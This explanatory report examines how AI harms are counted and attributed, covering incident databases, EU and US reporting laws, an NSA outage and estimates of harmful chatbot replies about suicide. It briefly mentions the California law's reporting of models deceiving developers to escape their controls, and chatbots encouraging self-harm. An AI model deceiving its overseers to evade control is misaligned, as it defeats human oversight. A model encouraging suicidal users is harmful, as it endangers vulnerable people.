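# Attributing Real-World Harms to AI: Baselines, Causal Coding and Counterfactuals

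## What makes a count of AI harms circular?

Counts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) now cover suicides after long conversations with chatbots, self-driving car crashes, job losses and fraud using cloned voices. Most public counts start from news reports. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), an archive of alleged AI harms that volunteers submit and editors check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses language models to sort news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the AIM.

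People cite such totals as evidence of what AI does. A total is poor evidence if someone decided at an earlier step that AI was the cause and readers mistake that decision for a finding. This mistake is circular attribution, which means using something that rests on the assumption that AI caused a harm as evidence that it did. It can happen without dishonesty, and epidemiologists know most of its forms from their long experience of counting cases of disease.

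### Cases, rates and harms that AI made happen

"AI harms" can mean three different quantities. One is the number of recorded cases, which are events that somebody noticed, connected with AI and wrote down. This number depends on the case definition, the written conditions an event must meet to be counted. It depends just as much on ascertainment, the process by which people notice, report and record cases. A looser definition or more reporters would raise the number even if the same events occurred.

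A rate divides the number of cases by exposure, which is the amount of use or contact that gives a harm the opportunity to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. *Lesson 1* of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives an example from 2003, when Pennsylvania had 140,660 births and Delaware had 11,264. Delaware still had the higher birth rate, at 13.8 per 1,000 women aged 15–44 compared with 11.4 in Pennsylvania. Ranking AI companies by their number of incidents likewise ignores exposure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But OpenAI's ChatGPT also had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected, so the ranking alone can't show whether the product is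 dangerous or just widely used.

Another category is harms that would not have happened without AI. For a single case, the but-for test is whether the harm would have happened without the suspected cause. For a whole population, researchers need a baseline, the number of harms expected without the cause, which they subtract from the observed number to get the excess. Even a carefully measured rate can't replace this comparison. Suicides per million chatbot users would be well above zero even if chatbots were harmless, because users would still die by suicide for the reasons other people do.

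### A million chatbot users

In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot for a year. Based on similar people who don't use it, a statistician expects 140 suicides among them. The death registers show 154. That year, the press reports 30 suicides among these users in stories that mention a chatbot.

The baseline is 140 deaths, so the excess is 14. A headline figure of 30 is the number of stories. If the chatbot saved nobody, at least 16 of those 30 people would, on these figures, have died that year anyway. A headline figure of 154 is the number of users who died, most of whom would have died that year even if the chatbot had never existed. Because all 154 were users, they all have a chat history, and a determined reporter could mention the chatbot in a story about each death. Even if the chatbot were harmless, the reporter could expect to find about 140 such stories.

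The 14 is shaky too. Suicides vary from year to year even when the underlying risk stays put. If the deaths are independent of one another, their number follows roughly a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

$$\sqrt{140} \approx 11.8$$

A year with 154 or more deaths then happens by chance about one time in eight. The 154 observed deaths are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of about 131 to 180, which is between 9 fewer and 40 more than the expected 140. This range assumes that 140 is exactly right. If the chatbot's users are lonelier than the people used for the baseline, the right baseline might be 150 and the excess 4. The excess is also a net figure, so an excess of 14 could mean 34 deaths caused and 20 prevented.

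Vaccine researchers routinely calculate how many cases of an illness would follow vaccination by coincidence. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, calculated that 10 million vaccinated people would have 7.71 coincidental cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest for vaccine safety* concludes only that further investigation may be warranted when reports exceed the expected number. That caution seems right, because *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with past rates on negative controls, outcomes that the vaccine should not affect, and the method wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of them. An excess can therefore be measured without circularity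 and still not be caused by the vaccine.

### Four ways to assume the answer

A count is circular by definition when its case definition includes the suspected cause. CDC's *Lesson 6*, on outbreak investigation, calls this "a common mistake" and gives the example of a building where investigators suspect the west wing is the source of an illness. If they define a case as illness among people who worked in the west wing, every patient will have worked there. They should instead include people who worked anywhere in the building, and then compare the wings.

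CDC's own work shows how easily a case definition can be mistaken for a finding. In 2019, young Americans were falling ill with an unexplained lung injury. CDC's *2019 Lung Injury Surveillance Primary Case Definitions* (2019) required a confirmed patient to have vaped, or "dabbed" (a similar practice), in the 90 days before symptoms. Someone with the same injury who had never done either could not be counted as a case. Yet a CDC report, quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *CDC puts a name to vaping-related lung disease*, described the use of vaping products as "the only commonality among all cases", a result the definition had all but guaranteed. The agency did say that it had not found the cause, and its other findings were more informative. For example, 76% of 572 patients reported using products containing THC, the psychoactive compound in cannabis, which the definition did not require.

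A purer AI example is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), which looked at 2,811 attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper linked 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" gangs, and its summary stated that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. The 2,272 is the sum of all eight rows in the paper's table of gangs: LockBit with 815 attacks, RansomHub with 548, Akira with 314 and five smaller ones. Every attack by a gang with the label counted, whether or not the gang used AI in it. The reference for Akira is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the two years of the count. The business school MIT Sloan withdrew the paper when security experts ridiculed it (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*) and promised a revised version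 (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*).

Incident databases can be misused in the same way. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a version of the but-for test to apply before they admit an allegation. A researcher who then counts the database's records to show that AI was a but-for cause is counting the editors' judgments. Atherton and McGregor state that the archive does not adjudicate every event independently, and they warn against using its counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure. Labels for deeper causes carry a similar risk, because a table of them shows what classifiers believed about the causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the case of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which a classifier working from publicly reported facts attributed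 to "distributional bias".

Circularity by ascertainment is harder to see, because the case definition itself can be sound. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* describes how the problem arises when researchers watch exposed people for an outcome more closely than unexposed people. *Diagnostic suspicion bias* (Morgenstern, 2018) gives a clinical example, in which a patient with several known risk factors for heart disease may get a very extensive work-up even for atypical chest pain. Research on the resulting diagnoses then favours the risk factors doctors already believed in, and others stay hidden. Suppose that coroners open the chat logs of dead teenagers but not of dead sixty-year-olds. Chatbots will soon appear to be a particular danger to teenagers, whether or not they are. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a series of filters, one of which is that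 somebody must recognise the harm as an AI failure, so the database includes only harms that someone already suspected AI of causing.

Circularity by recycled source occurs when one claim is repeated in several places and mistaken for several pieces of evidence. Five months after the ransomware paper, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a trade site that the attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". The article and the paper both relied on the same table of eight gangs. The AIID and AIM databases also probably share a large part of their sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on both databases and a third repository.

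Mengesha and colleagues seem to have run into this problem themselves. They wanted to know in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They had a language model search the AIID, and it estimated two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. They noted that the database pointed in the same direction as their main estimate, but that estimate also rests on figures that OpenAI published about its users.

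That estimate is a good illustration of circularity by shared input, in which the numerator and the denominator of a rate depend on the same assumption. For exposure, they took the number of US chatbot users each week and assumed that 0.15% of them have a conversation of the relevant kind, a share OpenAI had reported for its own users. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For harm, they multiplied those same conversations by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's own tests: around 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The results were 2.4 million and 4 million. Dividing harm by exposure, they found that harm per conversation had fallen by nearly half:

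$$\frac{2.4}{4} = 0.60 \qquad \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.33$$

Any error in the number of conversations that is the same in every month cancels here, but so does any information that number might have provided. The result therefore reflects OpenAI's test results, weighted by how many people were chatting each month. The newer models may well reply better, but the calculation doesn't independently check that. The tests also used what OpenAI called challenging conversations, which may not resemble ordinary ones. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty, they drew harm and exposure independently, although they had computed one from the other. They say that the figures are proxies and rate their confidence as medium.

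### Harms that nobody connects with AI

The opposite error is to leave out a harm because nobody suspected AI. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where the press does not write in English. No single applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist covers it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody describes the pattern. Slow harms can be missed too, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* lists growing dependence, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble among those that rarely produce a reportable event. Every incident in that study entered the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

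Comparing totals with a baseline will not always work in such cases. *The WHO Algorithm for Causality Assessment of Adverse Effects Following Immunization* notes that if a vaccine caused 1% of the deaths from common diseases, the rise might go unnoticed. In the invented example, 1% of the baseline is 1.4 deaths, against a standard deviation of nearly 12. With a hundred million users, it would be 140 deaths on a baseline of 14,000, with a standard deviation of about 118, so the increase could still be mistaken for normal variation between years.

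The number of recorded cases is a minimum for the true total if the records are accurate and the event's definition makes no causal claim, as with conversations in which a chatbot gave a certain kind of reply. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harms as a minimum too, on the grounds that true harm cannot fall below what is already on record, but this doesn't work for deaths that AI caused. The 30 newspaper stories exceed the excess of 14 deaths, and perhaps only three of those 14 are among them, so a list can be too long and still omit most of the deaths it should contain.

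### Who uses the counts, and what a wrong one costs

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in banks, consultancies, governments, universities and campaign groups. They wanted trend estimates to support government research and advocacy, justify spending on oversight, and inform updates to the European Union's code of practice for AI models. In a survey of 44 practitioners, many of them the same people, 95% said they would use other researchers' results if the methods were sound. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) builds an incident index for pricing insurance, partly from the AIID, and acknowledges that press attention inflates the series while growing familiarity with AI may deflate it. *Whose Risks Count?* compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors.

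An insurer that trusts an inflated count will overcharge firms or refuse to cover some that were acceptable risks. A security chief who believed the 80% figure might buy defences against AI and neglect the methods the gangs were actually using. A false attribution also tends to end the search for other causes, as in Morgenstern's chest-pain example. After a suicide, that may mean nobody asks about the debts or the untreated depression. If a regulator shuts down a chatbot because of the 30 stories, any deaths it would have prevented will happen.

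When the count is too low, a hazardous product stays on sale, the insurer's premiums don't cover its claims, and injured people struggle to be heard. An undercount can also last longer than an overcount. Critics could challenge the ransomware figure in detail because Siegel and colleagues had published their list of gangs, but they can't examine a harm that nobody has recorded.

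## How do incident databases and laws decide that AI caused a harm?

Counting an event as an AI harm requires a rule about causes. The AIID's editors follow a written guide, while AIM has a language model apply a definition. Under recent laws, the company that made the system is the first to decide. These rules differ enough that the same event can count as an AI harm under one and not under another.

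### The AIID's editors

In the AIID guide's second version, dated October 2026, Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". "Alleged" means editors need a supporting source, but not proof. "Implicated" means the system played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause. Editors test this by asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

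That phrase makes the test easier to pass than the plain but-for test. Suppose a swindler clones a young man's voice and talks his grandmother out of $5,000. Without the software, the swindler might have imitated the voice himself and got the same $5,000. In that case the theft would still have happened, but in a different way, so the incident qualifies. This rule is sensible for an archive of how AI features in harm, but a count of such records doesn't show how many additional thefts AI caused. Editors must also apply the test using published sources, which rarely contain evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The but-for test is one item in the guide's "60-Second Check".

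The but-for question is the third of five that a submission must pass:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Is the system causally implicated?
4. Is there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

If a company's AI programme leaks employee data because of ordinary access controls, the event fails the third question, since no AI component caused the leak. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm when a bank employee stops a transfer to a voice-cloning scammer, but usually not when a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. A total of AIID incidents can therefore include events in which nobody was hurt.

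Atherton and McGregor class an aggregate study as an "issue", not an incident, if it reports a pattern without identifying individual cases. A careful study that found an excess of suicides among chatbot users would therefore be an issue, while a press report of one suicide after a chatbot conversation could be an incident. The rule suits an archive of events, but it excludes the kind of evidence that could best show how many deaths AI caused.

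Editors can also reverse a decision. If later reporting undermines a core premise, such as the claim that a video was a deepfake, they should pause work on the record or revise it. If nothing supports the AI claim any more, they may reclassify the record or remove it. This works only if someone publishes the correction and an editor sees it. Atherton and McGregor do not adjudicate every claim, and they tell researchers that an incident's title summarises what sources claim and is not a finding of technical causation.

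### AIM's automatic labels

AIM uses language models to classify events, and no editor asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Its material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out AI-related events that don't seem to involve harm or a risk of it. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify the text of each article in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. A third model writes the title and summary from three articles by highly ranked outlets.

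The models apply the OECD's definition, which counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition does not limit how indirect the causal link can be. The OECD states that it does not independently verify information from news outlets.

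Taking a vote across articles is a reasonable way to correct a single misreading, but it counts an unproven claim ten times if ten outlets repeat it. AIM also handles late corrections poorly, because it collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a retraction published after a week might add an entry to the database.

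AIM does publish the model's reason for each label, so readers can check the labels. One entry from November 2025, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, groups ten articles from five days. The reason at the top of the entry is about conspiracy theories and eating disorders and doesn't mention suicide. It matches, word for word, the reason given for the first article, an India Today story about leaked ChatGPT conversations.

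Two of the ten articles have "Opinion" in their headlines, and the model labelled both as incidents. Its explanation for the Yahoo article was that "reports of deaths by suicide linked to chatbot interactions" showed the harms were occurring. Its explanation for the Pocono Record article was that the design and operation of AI systems had "played a pivotal role" in harms that included several suicides. An opinion article can describe real deaths, but its author's view that a chatbot caused them does not establish that it did. It is unclear whether either article would pass the AIID's first question, since each is mainly an argument about a type of product.

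The model also treated a count of users as evidence of causation. One article reported OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mania or psychosis each week. The model's stated reason was that the data showed "a direct or indirect causal link" between using ChatGPT and significant harms to health. But the estimate doesn't show that more users have these symptoms than would have them without ChatGPT, so citing this entry as evidence that chatbots cause psychosis would be circular.

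### Six links and a second set of labels

The OECD has a more detailed scheme for reports that people submit themselves. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for such a report, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. Annex C offers six answers, and the OECD calls the first three direct and the other three indirect.

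| Link | When it applies | Example from the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output is the primary reason | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
| Contributing factor | The system plays a secondary role | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | The system misses something it should have handled | A fraud detector fails to flag suspicious transactions |
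| Overreliance and intentional misuse | People trust the system too much, or use it to do harm | A physician accepts a wrong treatment suggestion |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | A system violates data protection law |

Submitters may choose several links for one incident and add their own. This makes the scheme useful for describing how AI was involved, but adding up the categories would count some incidents more than once. The last category is not a type of causation, because breaking a law is not the same as causing a harm.

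Harm from a "failure to act" is harder to attribute because the answer depends on whether the AI system is compared with a working system or with no system. If a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment, a better detector might have prevented the loss, but the payment would also have gone through with no detector. Annex C does not require submitters to choose between these comparisons.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adds labels to records in the AIID. A language model reads the reports and sorts each incident by type of risk and severity. It also labels whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. These labels help users search and compare the records, but the model doesn't recheck the editors' decision that AI was implicated. Labeling a human as the cause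 usually means that a person used AI to do harm, not that AI was irrelevant.

### What companies must report

Reporting laws give the first decision to the company, which may have logs that no journalist can see but also has reasons to doubt that its product hurt anyone. The European Union's AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

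- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its AI system, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within ten days. For critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. Requiring only suspicion suits early warning, which is one of the rule's purposes, but a total of reported deaths would include cases in which the provider had not established that a link was even reasonably likely.

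Under paragraph 13 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect effects also count, such as when a system misreads a medical scan and leads a physician to choose a harmful treatment.

This is another but-for test tied to the particular form of the harm. The Commission asks whether the harm would have happened if the system had not malfunctioned, whereas AIID editors can ask whether it would have happened without the system. Suppose doctors miss 20 of 100 tumours on their own and 10 with an AI tool, which wrongly cleared all 10. If a correct reading would have saved those patients, the malfunction caused 10 harms under paragraph 13, even though doctors missed 10 fewer tumours with the tool than without it. A regulator looking for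 faults needs the number of harms the malfunction caused, while a hospital deciding whether to keep the tool needs the change in missed tumours.

Paragraph 14 narrows the rule again by requiring that the system was being used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way, and by excluding incidents due to unexpected uses or errors by users. In one of the OECD's examples of human error, a self-driving car detects a likely collision and tries to change lanes, but the driver doesn't understand why and prevents the lane change. Under Annex C this is an AI incident with an indirect link, but paragraph 14 would exclude it if the provider could not have expected the driver's mistake.

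The guidance may change. The AI Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's web page has only a draft, which was open for consultation until 7 November 2025. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

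Article 73 seems to keep its original date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so in practice the reporting duty probably has little to apply to until December 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office if the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. As in the AIID, a report is also not a finding that AI caused the harm.

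California's SB 53 is much narrower. It requires developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries that result from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars of property in a single incident. Developers must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, even if nobody is hurt.

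New York's RAISE Act was amended to bring it close to the California law. It has similar triggers but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. One person's suicide after months of chatbot conversations would normally fall outside both laws, though it could easily enter the AIID. We will therefore learn very little about ordinary harms from the number of reports under these laws.

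### One outage under every rule

On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that it uses for classified communications. The agency said this happened "during scheduled routine maintenance", according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

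Clayton blamed the patches in remarks to Fox. The Associated Press reporters made the link to AI, adding that it had helped to find the PHP flaws. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials again blamed only patching at a congressional hearing the next day. Clayton attributed the faster pace of patching to advances in "compute, and in applications", while members of Congress explicitly named AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA itself made the connection to AI-found flaws. Starks mentions a Washington Sun report about briefings in Congress that made the same link. Stanciuc's article also seems to rely on that report, in which case the two articles are not independent evidence.

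There is good evidence that AI helped find the flaws. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a key role. But the but-for test depends on whether the NSA would have had the same outage without AI, which is hard to determine given the history of the flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traced one of the two flaws to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers debated a fix for months, partly because nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code on other people's machines. A review by AI companies in August 2026 drew serious attention to both flaws.

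Without that review, the NSA probably wouldn't have been installing these particular fixes in November. It might have installed them a year later and had the same outage then, so AI may have affected when the outage happened more than how likely it was. The table applies each rule to these facts, leaving aside where the laws apply.

| Rule | Likely verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Probably not an incident, but arguable | Outages need a documented serious consequence |
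| AIM | Probably an incident if the articles mention AI | Using AI to find flaws indirectly led to the disruption |
| Annex C | "Contributing factor", or a link the submitter adds | The AI system worked, and its part was secondary |
| MIT tracker | No label unless the AIID admits the event | It classifies AIID records |
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidance | Not a serious incident | No AI system malfunctioned, and the disruption was reversible |
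| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not reportable | No known death, injury or catastrophic harm |

The AIID verdict is the least certain. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an outage is not ordinarily an AI incident, however many people it affects, and that a software flaw is generally an "issue" rather than an incident until someone exploits it. But they list "loss of critical access" among the consequences that can turn an outage into an incident, and an intelligence agency cut off from a classified network might qualify. An editor would also have to decide whether AI was part of the cause or only incidental.

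The case does not meet several of the EU rule's requirements. The AI that found the flaws worked as intended, so there is no malfunction to remove when asking whether the harm would still have happened. The Commission's draft reserves "irreversible" for damage such as lost records that nobody can reconstruct, or equipment that would take years to replace. The NSA's network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

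None of the rules requires anyone to consider what would have happened if the flaws had stayed open. Attackers might have found them first and done more damage than the patch. Senator Mark Warner, whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues quote, thought the week's disruptions were probably unintended results of efforts to make systems safer. An outage can be a gross harm of AI-assisted security work even if that work prevents more harm than it causes.

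Two coders could fill in this table differently. Researchers usually measure such disagreement with the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement. Neither Atherton and McGregor's guide nor the OECD's account of AIM's method reports kappa or any other measure of agreement. The OECD page also puts AIM's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The chatbot entry allows a very small test of consistency, because two television stations, KRCR and KVII, ran an article with the same headline and the model classified each copy separately. It labelled both as incidents. Its explanation for KRCR's copy was that what the lawsuits alleged "constitutes direct harm to health". Its explanation for KVII's copy was first that ChatGPT "is alleged to have caused direct harm" and then that the harms had materialised. The labels agree, but both times the model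 treated an allegation as a fact, and kappa can be high even when every coder makes the same error.

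## What does a rising number of recorded incidents show?

Even if every coder agreed on every label, the number of records could rise for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Mengesha and colleagues separate three factors: exposure, the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and the chance that somebody notices a harm and reports it. Their product is the count:

$$\text{records} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{chance of being recorded}$$

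Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, one in 10,000 causes harm, and a database records 5% of those harms. The database would then record 50 incidents a year. The table shows how that count could double.

| What changes | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 | Share recorded | Harms | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 1 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
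| Danger per conversation doubles | 10 million | 2 | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| All three grow by 26% | 12.6 million | 1.26 | 6.3% | 1,588 | 100 |
| Danger halves, use triples, reporting improves | 30 million | 0.5 | 7% | 1,500 | 105 |

Someone who sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. A regulator would want to fix the chatbot if each conversation had become more dangerous, but not if journalists were just paying more attention.

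The formula also assumes that each record represents one harm, which is often untrue. Atherton and McGregor let AIID editors keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a scam, alongside separate records for events within it. In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), two entries dated 1 December 2026 appear to cover the same breach of Canadian government networks. One of them also covers a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and AIM's language model labelled this as realised harm.

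### Chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the three factors for one kind of harm. Their method starts with a question in four parts, a structure they call SORT. In this case study the parts were:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
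- **Timeframe:** each calendar year, here 2024 and 2025

The risk event is a bad reply, not a death, so the study can't show whether chatbots cause suicides.

The next step is to grade the evidence for harm and for exposure. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and tier 3 relies on a range suggested by experts. In tier 4, the analyst abstains, for example because the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result. Using this scheme, Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.

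For chatbots, they first searched the databases, where a language model found two matching AIID incidents in 2024, both suicides of individuals, and 12 in 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about many people. Two of the composites raised the model's estimate of total harms from 2 to at least 10,014. One of these two was a statement by OpenAI about users who were exposed to a possible bad reply. The statement doesn't show that they received one, so the model seems to have counted exposure as harm.

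The model's agreement with human coders does not show that these totals are right. On chatbots, its average kappa with them was 0.81, compared with 0.68 between the humans, but this measured agreement on which incidents to pick, not on the number of harms. The written procedure also requires the analyst to abstain if either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

AIM's matches rose almost tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

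Individual cases in the AIID also tripled, from two to six. That happens to match the growth in exposure that Mengesha and colleagues estimated, but eight cases are too few to show much. If the expected number of cases had been the same in both years, there would still be about a one in seven chance of at least six of the eight falling in 2025.

### From 0.15% of users to millions of conversations

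Because the databases were so sparse, the main estimates came from tier 2. They depend heavily on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all US chatbot users to get their exposure estimates of 4 million and 12 million conversations, which correspond to averages of about 51 million and 154 million weekly users.

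OpenAI said the 0.15% came from an initial analysis and warned that small differences in measurement could change the figure considerably. OpenAI also has to accept some false alarms from its detection system. Suppose 1,000 of a million users discuss suicidal plans, and a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly.

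Press coverage dropped some of this caution. Dataconomy (2025) put the share at "precisely 0.15 percent", and heise online's *ChatGPT* referred to "millions of people" each week, although 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million.

Mengesha and colleagues got their harm estimates, 2.4 million and 4 million conversations, by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's tests. Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation changed by a factor of

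$$\frac{4/2.4}{12/4} \approx 0.56$$

They printed the division upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but drew the right conclusion that harm per conversation had fallen. Their scheme has four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

They classified the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. The label is easy to misread, because they estimated that the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

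They also gave each class a weight: 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable. To calculate these weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Under their formulas, about 82% of draws are Mitigating and 14% Escalating, but a further adjustment moves weight to Unclassifiable when draws differ on the direction of a trend. The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that harm per conversation fell while exposure rose.

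### What the falling rate measures

Harm per conversation here is only the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's evaluations, averaged over the year and weighted by monthly use. The 2024 average is 60% regardless of use. The 2025 average would be 40% if use had been equal in every month, but it is 33% because more people were chatting late in the year, when the models scored better.

For those evaluations, OpenAI chose examples that were especially likely to produce undesired replies, and it stated that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". So the true number of harmful conversations could be far below 4 million.

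The trend could still hold despite this problem if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same proportion, but the size of the improvement in OpenAI's results differs between tests. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used imply a fall of 87%, from 60% to 8%. If the clinicians' figure applied from August 2025 onwards, harm per conversation would have fallen by about 30% between the two years instead of 44%.

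OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real use fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. This is better evidence that replies improved, but it still comes from the company, and without an absolute rate, readers can't calculate the number of harmful conversations.

The weights have a related problem. The simulation treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, even though one was calculated from the other. Letting the shared errors cancel would raise the weight for Mitigating to about 80%, which would make the result look firmer without adding any evidence about chatbots.

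Mengesha and colleagues defend the use of trends on the grounds that stable biases cancel when the method of measurement stays fixed. This is true only if the bias is a constant proportion. If a database records 5% of harms in both years, twice as many records means twice as many harms. But if a database contains 100 false records every year, a doubling of real harms from 10 to 20 looks like a rise from 110 to 120 records.

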